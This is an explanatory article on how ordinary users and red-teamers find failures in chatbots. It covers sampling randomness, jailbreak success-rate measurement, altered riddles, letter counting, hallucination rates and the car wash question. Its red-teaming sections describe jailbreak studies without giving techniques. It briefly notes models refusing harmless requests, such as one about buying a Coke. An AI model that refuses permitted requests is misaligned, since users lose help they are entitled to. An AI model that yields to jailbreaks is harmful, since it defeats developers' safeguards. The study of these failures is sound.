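# How easily ordinary users find failures in large language models, and what the failures show

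## What counts as a failure and what makes one easy to find

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and ChatGPT alone has about a billion users a week. Adversarial probing means giving a model questions or requests intended to make it fail. Researchers do this professionally, and people with no technical training do it for fun, by asking a chatbot a riddle with a catch in it or trying to talk it into producing something its developer forbids. When they succeed, a screenshot often spreads online, and readers tend to conclude either that the model fails like this all the time or that it lacks some basic ability. Both may be true, but the screenshot alone isn't enough to establish either, because it doesn't show how many tries it took, which version of the model answered,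 or whether the same question would get the same answer again.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

Developers build a chat model in two main stages. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns the patterns of language and much information about the world. In post-training, they reward the answers they want and penalise the rest. Most models also learn to refuse certain requests at this stage.

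When a user types a question, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the pick as a weighted random draw, known as sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose the model gives "yes" a 70% chance of being the first word of its answer and "no" a 30% chance. At a temperature of 1, the draw uses those chances. At 0.5 they become about 84% and 16%, and at 2 about 60% and 40%. At 0 the software should always pick "yes". So two people who ask the same question can get opposite answers, and because each later word depends on the earlier ones, a different first word can change the whole answer.

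Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) traces some of the variation to providers processing many users' requests together, which changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these tiny rounding differences had a significant effect where the model gave a token a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and almost none where the probability was close to 0 or 1. A question that leaves the model nearly evenly split is therefore the most likely to get a right answer for one user and a wrong one for the next. Answers can also change because providers may release a new version of a model under the same name without telling anyone.

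A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, compares models with and without reasoning on a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it drowns. The model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and then justified each line. The reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean. The extra text takes computing time, and companies give some users more of it than others.

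Two people who both asked "ChatGPT" may have used different models, partly because ChatGPT combines several and a user's plan largely determines which of them answers. In August 2026, OpenAI made a new model the default for free users, smaller than the one subscribers get. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in the company's own test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with the smaller model than with an older one, and 68% less common with the larger model. By those figures, the smaller model still gave such answers about a fifth more often than the larger. Free users can press a button for more reasoning, but they still get the smaller model. Subscribers choose a thinking level, and if they hit a usage limit, ChatGPT may switch to another model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in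 ChatGPT*.

The arrangements also keep changing. Until December 2025, ChatGPT automatically sent some of its free users' harder questions to a reasoning model, but OpenAI then stopped this, Gizmodo reported. A free user who asked the same riddle in November and again in January could have got answers from two quite different models. Many users are unaware of any of this and assume that "ChatGPT is ChatGPT", as The Decoder put it in *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users*.

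### Wrong answers and broken rules

Users who probe a model find two kinds of failure. In a wrong-answer failure, the model gets something wrong that its developer built it to get right, such as a sum, a date or a piece of common sense. Users often look for these failures with trick questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash just down the road. Most people can answer a trick question, but its wording contains an obvious cue to the wrong answer. In a rule-breaking failure, the model produces something its developer trained it or set it up to refuse. A jailbreak is an input that causes a rule-breaking failure. It has to get past the safeguards, which include the model's refusal training and any separate filters on its inputs and outputs.

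A wrong answer is at least some evidence that the model can't do a task, while a successful jailbreak usually means that the model could already do what the user asked and the safeguards failed to prevent it.

A user might ask when a minor eighteenth-century composer died and get a confident, false date. This is a wrong-answer failure, of the sort researchers call a hallucination, but the user will probably never find out. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of people taking tests with an AI assistant, those who knew the subject were more likely to recognise and ignore the assistant's false statements, while the others often did not. Trick questions are appealing partly because almost anyone can see that the answer is wrong.

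Biased answers are harder to classify. If a user asks a neutral question about two job applicants and the model favours one because of where he studied, this is most naturally a wrong answer, since the user bypassed no safeguard and the model should have given a better answer. If the user set out to extract contemptuous remarks about graduates of certain universities and got them, the model broke a rule. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate attempts of this sort in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited twenty South Koreans from stigmatised regional universities and had them judge the model's output themselves. The participants knew the prejudice at first hand, but they labelled 14 of their 82 attempts "ambiguous".

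People disagree about many of the harms that probing looks for. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, sorted 104 papers by the risk they studied. Of these, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaks of private data. Some test requests are also harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, went through 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and found that some asked for nothing worse than tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine. A test that includes harmless requests counts a model's acceptable answers as failures.

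Models also make the opposite mistake and refuse harmless requests. Feffer and colleagues mention a model that refused to give information about buying a can of Coke. This refusal belongs with the wrong answers, even though safeguards caused it, because the user asked a proper question and did not get a proper answer. Developers have to balance such refusals against the risk of jailbreaks, because a model that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak but also useless.

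Some odd answers are not failures. If a model is asked how many days are between Monday and Friday, three is correct counting only the days in between, and four is correct by subtraction. Before scoring an answer like this as wrong, it is worth checking whether people agree on a different one when given the same question under the same conditions. Researchers call this comparison a human baseline.

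### Red-teaming

Red-teaming is probing that an organisation arranges in order to find and report failures. The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, in exercises that modelled Soviet behaviour. The term has no agreed definition in AI. Among the cases that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, some developers had hand-picked experts test for six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers and visitors to live events had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Because their sessions were short, these testers focused on areas where harmful output was easy to get and avoided harder ones.

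Red teaming does not require technical skill. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats it as an exercise in critical thinking that legal or management staff can also do. Most of the recent literature, however, has moved towards automation. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which only 38 relied on people.

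The same researchers tested whether the instructions matter by giving an AI attacker 45 versions of a red-teaming brief and running 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the brief included examples of harm and less often when it defined harm. The attacker was a program, so the pattern may not hold for human testers, but it is a reason to check what instructions a study's participants received before comparing their success rate with another study's.

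### Four things "easy to find" can mean

One example is enough to prove that a failure is possible, and some red-teaming aims at no more than that. To call a failure easy to find is a stronger claim, and people use the phrase for at least four quantities:

- the share of people who succeed at least once
- the share of attempts that succeed
- the time, or the number of attempts, before the first success
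- whether the failure repeats when someone sends the same prompt again

These can differ widely, and published figures often don't make clear which one they measure. In the South Korean study, 52 of the 82 attempts succeeded, or 63%, and the average participant had 2.6 successes in 45 minutes. That average could mean that everyone succeeded two or three times, or that half the group succeeded about five times and the rest never did. Each attempt was a whole conversation, with 6.7 exchanges on average and 26 at the longest, so there was less than one success for every ten exchanges. The attempts also weren't equally likely to succeed, because most participants got nowhere at first and improved markedly after their first success.

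Research on jailbreaks usually reports an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because the figure is normally the share of forbidden requests for which the attack worked, and studies differ on how many tries each request gets. An earlier study tried each of 160 requests once on Llama 2, an old model, and reported a rate of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% when they had the model answer each of the same requests fifty times at a high temperature and counted the attack as successful on a request if it worked at least once.

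Studies skip repetition more often than any other measure. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) complain in *The Great Pretender* that a standard test treats a prompt that works once in ten tries the same as one that works every time. In their own experiments, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when a success had to hold up ten times in a row. The entire drop came from the automated judge, which gave different verdicts on the same answer. Overall scores can also hide changes in individual results. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 generated test cases for the same 43 software requirements three times. About 96% of the output was valid each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements.

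An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. A hundred people each spend an hour trying to get a forbidden answer out of a chatbot, at three minutes an attempt. Half of them have succeeded at least once after 51 minutes, and 56 have by the end of the hour. But only 80 of their 2,000 attempts worked, a rate of 4%. When someone resends the 80 successful prompts, each works again about one time in ten. The safeguards therefore look fairly solid against any single request but weak against a determined person who keeps trying.

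A flaw can also be hard to find, with only two people in a hundred discovering it by chance, yet work every time once it is known, so that anyone who reads about it can use it right away.

### Who counts as a non-expert

All four figures depend on who does the probing. A "non-expert" or "novice" can be someone who knows little about language models, has never tried to jailbreak one, or does not know the subject of the conversation. The "novices" in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) were 24 undergraduates, of whom 21 had taken or were taking an introductory machine learning course and three had taught themselves. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic asked would-be red-teamers to rate their own jailbreaking experience, from newcomers to full-time hunters of paid "bug bounties", so a newcomer could be a professional programmer. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) judged users by their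 subject knowledge and classed 63.9% of those in 25,033 conversations as novices.

Kim and colleagues chose their twenty participants for their experience of prejudice, regardless of what they knew about AI. The group was still better prepared than casual chatbot users. Participants had a 20-minute introduction and optional templates to work from, one was studying computer science, and another sought out and read academic papers on jailbreaking.

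A useful definition of "non-expert" for judging what ordinary users can do is a person with no training in machine learning, security or jailbreaking, whatever else they know. Their other knowledge still affects which failures they notice. A nurse who has never heard of jailbreaks may immediately catch a wrong dosage that a hobbyist who can get past a chatbot's safeguards in minutes may miss. If one study recruited nurses and another recruited hobbyists, their results would not be comparable, even if both studies used the same model and called their participants "non-experts".

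Inexperienced users are also less likely to notice failures. According to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), the users most fluent with AI run into more failures than novices do, partly because they attempt harder tasks. Fluent users tend to push back when an answer goes off track, so 59% of the failures they met were visible in the conversation, compared with 12% for the least fluent users. A low number of failure reports from beginners is therefore only weak evidence that the model seldom failed them.

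## The simple errors that users find

Most of the wrong answers that people post online fall into a few types. Chatbots have miscounted letters, said that the smaller of two decimals was the larger, given the well-known solution to a riddle that had been changed, lost track of who is whose sister, used an irrelevant remark in a calculation, answered nonsense as if it made sense, and made up facts. They have also missed unstated conditions, as in the car wash question. These errors have different causes, and models have improved on some much faster than others.

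### Counting letters and comparing decimals

For a long time, many chatbots answered "two" when a user asked how many r's there are in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that the model never receives the letters. Software first cuts the text into tokens, using a vocabulary that developers build with byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pairs that most often appear together, so common words become one token and rarer words stay in pieces. The software may split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model then receives a number for each piece, and that number doesn't show how the piece is spelled.

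This makes counting letters harder, but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that letter counts add up across tokens. In "strawberry", the token "str" contains one r, "aw" none and "berry" two, which makes three. The vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle learn how many of each letter every token contains and add the numbers.

Experiments also suggest that tokens are only part of the explanation. In *CharBench* (2025), a test of many models, accuracy was more closely correlated with how often the letter occurred in the word than with how the word was split into tokens. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) had models count the items in a list. The models did 7 to 24 percentage points better on random strings of characters than on the comparison lists, although each random string used about four times as many tokens. When one model, Qwen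 32B, had to count 11 items of several words each, 85% of its answers were "12". Such answers look more like guesses at a plausible number than counting mistakes. The small open models in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) did little better than chance at counting letters, and those from the Gemma and Qwen families mostly answered "1" regardless of the word.

Many models also used to say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) mentions this error alongside letter counting. Tokens may contribute here too, since a tokeniser that splits numbers at the point leaves the model with an 11 and a 9 to compare. The training text probably adds to the problem, because 9.11 comes after 9.9 in software versions and numbered sections of documents.

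Malek and colleagues also tried a harder version of the strawberry question, in which the model had to count one letter throughout a paragraph. With five tries at each paragraph, o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, got every one right. GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first, got 15% right. But DeepSeek's R1, also a reasoning model, got at most 5% right, so reasoning was not enough by itself. Even o1 fell below 40% when it had to count three or more different words in a very long passage. All of these models are now old, and by November 2025 the leading chatbots could count the r's in "strawberry", though some still miscounted when the user misspelled it.

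### Why unlikely answers are harder

Models' tendency to guess a plausible number fits a broader explanation of these errors. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that training a language model mainly to predict the next word of internet text (autoregression) affects everything else it does. They predict that a model will do better when the task is common in internet text and when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if anyone could work out the single correct answer by following rules. They expect the likelihood of the question to matter too, but less.

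"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12, though neither is harder to undo. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13. When the shift was 12, the right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". Its answer is good English, and the first word has the right length and first letter, but the rest is unrelated to the message.

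GPT-4 also decoded messages more accurately when they were likely sequences of words, getting 51% of those right and 13% of unlikely ones. It reversed 97% of word lists correctly when the result was a likely sentence, and 53% when it was an unlikely one. Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the wrong result when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

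According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 was 97% accurate at counting the letters in a list when the answer was 30, but 17% accurate when it was 29, a number people write far less often.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior expectations, shows how this could happen. Under the rule, each possible answer's score is how well it fits the question times how common it is in general. If the model could count exactly, only the right answer would fit, and how common it was would make no difference. But suppose the right answer is 29 and the model has only a rough count, so 29 fits only three times as well as 30, while 30 is five times as common in text. The odds are then five to three in favour of 30, and the model will usually give that wrong answer.

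Reasoning training has weakened the effect since GPT-4. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1. It did far better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for the first letter. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, and it tended to write more reasoning before unlikely answers. It also sorted easy lists of words about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but was clearly better at alphabetical order when the researchers made the task harder by using only words that began with "i".

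On this account, the best way to find a failure is to ask a question that closely resembles a common one but has a different answer. Many users have come up with such questions without any theory, by editing riddles.

### Famous puzzles with a detail changed

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can save them by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one. If a user says that the five people are already dead, there is no reason to divert the trolley, but a model may still weigh five lives against one. This version comes from Misguided Attention, a public collection of altered puzzles and paradoxes. SourcePulse's *MisguidedAttention by cpldcpu* links such errors to the Einstellung effect, the human tendency to apply a familiar method where it no longer fits. Williams and Huckle's *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (2024) is a similar collection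 of 30 questions, 12 of them logic puzzles.

A model that fails an altered puzzle may have recalled the original answer, or it may be unable to solve even the easy version. Malek and colleagues separated these explanations by taking 97 well-known puzzles and making each one trivial with the smallest possible edit. In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some ingenuity. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they obviously can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and then all are maroon.

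The models did well on the hard original puzzles and poorly on the trivial versions. For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers then wrote a third version that kept the easy logic but changed the setting. In one, the chameleons became fans of rival football clubs who convert each other. Every model did better on these versions, so the models could handle at least some of the logic they had previously got wrong, and their errors came partly from the resemblance to a famous puzzle. Reasoning models made such errors too, often writing out steps from the solution to the hard puzzle and applying them to the easy one.

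*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles. Eleven models, the newest from May 2025, solved nearly all the original puzzles but did much worse than people on the variations. Prompting the models to reason in a more structured way helped but did not close the gap.

The best recent evidence comes from Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, who gave the same questions to nine models and 100 people. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the catch from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Each model answered each question ten times.

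| | Original riddles | Riddles with the catch removed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. Fascendini and colleagues also measured memorization directly by giving each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Two of the models reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

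The comparison with people is less even than it looks. Each person was given three original and three altered riddles in a mixed order, and so could notice that some were ordinary questions. The models were given one question at a time. They also had to answer with reasoning switched off and explain each answer in one sentence, so their scores are probably not the best they could do. The altered riddles often still ended by asking how this was possible, which usually signals a catch, so it might be reasonable for a model to answer as if the user had misquoted the riddle.

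Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar objection, that it is reasonable to expect a catch in anything worded like a riddle. They reply that the models still failed to check whether this riddle had one. The error is avoidable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than the people did on both kinds of riddle, under the same restrictions as the other models. Newer versions have since replaced it and the other leading models in the test.

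### Family relations and irrelevant details

Models also make errors on simple puzzles that aren't based on famous ones. For example, Alice has three brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does each of her brothers have? The answer is three, because Alice is a sister too. Counting her is the only reasoning step needed, but the wording doesn't prompt it, and the question puts the number two right next to the word "sisters". In *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), Nezhurina and colleagues built a set of tests around this puzzle and found that strong models of the time often failed it.

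An irrelevant detail can prompt a model to take a step that it should not take. If Tom picks 12 apples on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, and three of Tuesday's apples are small, he still has 27. A model that makes this error subtracts the three and answers 24. Nearly every number in a school exercise has a use, so training on thousands of these exercises can lead a model to use this one too.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on altered versions of a standard set of primary-school word problems. Malek and colleagues report that scores in that study fell when the problems included irrelevant information, and also when only the numbers changed. The second result suggests that the models had partly memorized the original problems, since a child who can add 12 and 15 can usually add 13 and 16. In 2025 Rajeev and colleagues made reasoning models more error-prone by attaching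 to mathematical problems sentences that did not even look relevant, such as a remark about cats.

Malek and colleagues combined the two difficulties. They generated word problems in which people gave, ate and swapped apples, so the model had to keep track of who had what. Then they mixed in statements about other people, for instance that someone was generous and enjoyed sharing food. The models sometimes overlooked a statement they needed among the irrelevant ones. They also failed more as the problems grew longer, even when they used the right method, because the small risk of error at each step adds up. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time has about an 82% chance of getting through ten steps without a mistake, but only about a 36% chance of getting through fifty.

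That explains why a reasoning model can do well on the short puzzles that users post but fail a long version that a patient person could solve. The figures are for models such as o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are several generations old. Today's models stay accurate over much longer tasks.

### Nonsense questions and obscure facts

If a user asks what year Norway sold Iceland to Portugal, a good answer is that it never did. A model that names a year has accepted a false premise. Training on next-word prediction encourages this, because the text after a question on the internet usually answers it rather than objecting to it. Developers therefore have to use post-training to teach models to object to false premises. In the early 2020s, GPT-3's fluent replies to nonsense questions set off a dispute over whether it could tell sense from nonsense.

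When a sound question asks about an obscure fact, the model may not know the answer, and it can either say so or guess. The company Artificial Analysis measures this choice with a test called AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions about business, law, health, the humanities, science and software. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as its wrong answers as a share of all its responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals.

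In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all questions. If a model with a 59% rate gets 750 of 1,000 questions right, it answers about 148 of the other 250 wrongly and gives a partial answer or none to the remaining 102. About 15% of all its responses are then wrong.

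Knowing more doesn't necessarily make a model guess less. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was therefore somewhat over half. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had rates of only 4% at some settings, but a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that can't have stored many facts, had a rate of 8%, which a model can achieve by declining to answer whenever it is unsure.

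Models have improved. When Artificial Analysis introduced the test, its *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October, the company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that models got worse.

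The test measures the knowledge stored in a model. A chatbot that can search the web will avoid some of these guesses, but it still needs enough stored knowledge to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a model that takes "MCP" in a software question to mean "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol".

### How far models have come

SimpleBench tests many of these weaknesses together. Its paper, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, describes over 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks, all of which a person with a high-school education should be able to answer. Each question has six options, so blind guessing would score about 17%. Each model answers the whole set five times, and the project reports the average score.

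| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |
| Nine people | | 83.7% |

In two years the best score rose from well under half to slightly above the human baseline. The last model score comes from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), which records the leaderboard as of 8 September. It also lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and the standard GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%. The project's introduction still lists Claude Fable, at 81.9%, as the top model, below the human baseline.

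The difference between 86.6% and 83.7% is too small to show whether models or people are better at these questions. Nine people answered 25 questions each. In a sample of 225 answers, chance alone gives a margin of error of about five points in either direction, and the differences between the nine people widen it further. Still, the best models are now about as good at these questions as the people were, whereas two years earlier a leading model did no better than random guessing.

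The step from GPT-4o to o1-preview suggests that much of this is due to reasoning, but other results on the SimpleBench leaderboard from late 2025 make that less certain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44.9% without reasoning and 46.4% with it. Two small reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, scored 18.1% and 22.8%, far below larger models that did not reason. Working through a problem gives a model the chance to notice a catch, but it still needs enough knowledge of everyday life to recognise one.

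A casual user who types only the question into a free chatbot may also get worse results than these. The test prompt includes instructions to work step by step and choose the most realistic answer, and Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes the prompt as designed to bring out the models' best performance.

### Better models or learned answers

When models start answering a famous trick question correctly, they may have become better at that kind of problem, or they may have learned the answer to that one question. Developers can add a viral question to the training data on purpose, or include it by accident because thousands of web pages discuss the question and give the answer after it spreads.

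*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the most advanced models correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" when asked directly, but still failed on slight variations of the question. Google's Gemini got it wrong when the user added an extra r to "strawberry" and a remark in parentheses. Other models failed on other misspelled words and on a made-up one. The paper also presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. The examples were hand-picked from a few attempts, so they don't show how common the weakness was.

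A new variant of the question is the natural check, but what it shows depends on how close it is to the original. "Strawberry" with an extra r has four r's, and a model that answers "three" has probably recalled the famous answer instead of counting, which doesn't prove that it can't count. With Malek and colleagues' chameleon puzzle, for example, models that failed a near copy of a famous puzzle did better when the same logic came in an unfamiliar setting. To test whether a model can count letters, a user can ask several times about each of a few ordinary words that aren't famous examples and that contain different numbers of the letter. A model that gets "strawberry" right and these words wrong has memorized an answer. If it gets the ordinary words right and fails only on the misspelled "strawberry", it can count but still gives the famous answer when the word looks familiar.

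The variants also need to be as hard as the original. A variant that combines a misspelling with a distracting remark tests more than counting, so a model could fail it for several reasons. It also helps to test an older model on the same variants. If the older model fails them and the newer one doesn't, the improvement goes beyond the viral question.

SimpleBench has more than 200 questions, so patching a few of them can't explain the rise in scores. The scores could still be somewhat inflated if many of the questions and answers are in the training data. Test-makers guard against this by keeping questions private. AA-Omniscience has both public and private questions, and across 86 models in October 2026, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public ones. If models had learned the published answers, they should have scored higher on the public questions than on the private ones.

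## The car wash question and hidden conditions

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all told him to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The post soon reached the technology forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

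The question contains a hidden condition, an unstated requirement that settles the answer. Ordinary requests for advice often do too. For example, the nearest pharmacy is no use if it can't fill the prescription. Several researchers later tested the car wash question under controlled conditions, so their findings can be compared with what the first four answers suggested.

### 53 models and 10,000 people

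Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one interface, ran the first large test within days. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) gave each model only the question, used its provider's default settings, and required it to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On the first try, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times.

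| Right answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The five reliable models were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The scores add up to 106 right answers in 530 runs, or 20%, almost the same rate as the 11 out of 53 on the first try. So one try per model was enough to estimate the average, but a poor guide to individual models. Perplexity's Sonar got the question right the first time and then wrong ten times in a row, while GLM-4.7 got it wrong the first time and then right six times out of ten.

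Nearly all the wrong answers argued that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into the wash, but still chose "walk". Some of the right answers were reasoned just as badly. Sonar answered correctly only once, arguing that driving 50 metres pollutes less than walking because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. It repeated this argument in the ten later runs but concluded each time that the user should walk.

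Someone using a chatbot might get different results, because the app's default settings may differ from those for developers. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the scientist Chris Hay says the models that fail are typically small or have reasoning switched off. Opper's results support this only in part. Grok 4.1 got eight out of ten with reasoning and none without it, but Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, got two. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older model built to be small and cheap, got all ten right, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro got four. Flash Lite may have used the fact that the car had to be at the car wash, or it may have had a general tendency to answer "drive". Ten right answers to one question aren't enough to tell which.

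Wunderlich also wanted to know how people would do. The polling company Rapidata put the same question, with the same two buttons, to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". That is better than 46 of the 53 models and about level with GPT-5, which got seven out of ten. (Wunderlich's own count is 48 models, but seven of them scored at least eight out of ten.)

People who don't read the question will still choose "drive" half the time, because there are only two buttons. The 28.5% of wrong answers could therefore mean that everyone read the question carefully and that share got it wrong, or that 57% tapped a button at random and everyone else answered correctly. The truth is probably somewhere in between. This makes the baseline a fair measure of how people answer a throwaway question on a screen, but a poor measure of how many would leave the car at home if they wanted it washed.

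### Whether the question is ambiguous

Many people objected that the question is unclear. It leaves out where the car is, and someone whose dirty car is parked 50 metres from a car wash has no real reason to ask. A listener who assumes the question is sincere might imagine a situation where it makes sense, such as a car that is already at the car wash and needs collecting. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, similarly argued that a model can hardly be expected to work out what a user wants when the question is deliberately unclear.

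If this were the main cause, the wrong answers should mention a car that is already at the car wash, but they seldom do. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question in a series of trials, with the distance changed to 100 metres, and sorted the failures by the model's stated reasoning. In about 70% of them, the model treated the question as one about distance, and in about 20% it added environmental or similar justifications. In the remaining 10%, it acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

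Jo also tested the objection more directly, though for another purpose. In one set of trials, Jo told the model that the user was at home and that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. This leaves little doubt about where the car is, yet the model answered correctly in only 6 of 20 trials, compared with 0 of 20 without the added facts. Ambiguity may therefore explain some of the failures, although the added facts also drew attention to the car, which could have helped by itself.

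The forced choice doesn't explain Sonnet 4.5's failures either. In Opper's test, the model had to pick one of two words and was wrong every time. In Jo's trials, it could respond freely, including by asking the user a question, and without extra instructions it was still wrong every time. When Jo followed up the wrong answers by asking how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases. That question nearly gives away the answer, but the corrections show that the model could use the condition once something pointed to it.

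### How models weigh distance against the condition

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, looked at how a model's answer changes with the distance. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which therefore allow researchers to read the exact probability of each possible next word. The researchers didn't let the models write anything. They added the word "Final:" after the question and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word:

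s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

If s is 0, the two words are equally likely. At +2.2, "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive", and at −2.4, "drive" is about eleven times as likely as "walk".

Li and colleagues tried six wordings of the question with the car wash 100 metres away, and six of the seven models favoured "walk" in all of them. Those six did little better on a question about filling the tank at a petrol station 50 metres away, where they favoured "drive" in 3 of 36 cases. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured "drive" every time on both questions. A third question, about walking or driving to a tyre shop to replace a flat tyre, is less useful because Li and colleagues count "drive" as correct, although driving on a flat tyre can ruin the wheel. Elsewhere in the paper, they use driving on a flat tyre as an example of a plan that breaks a condition.

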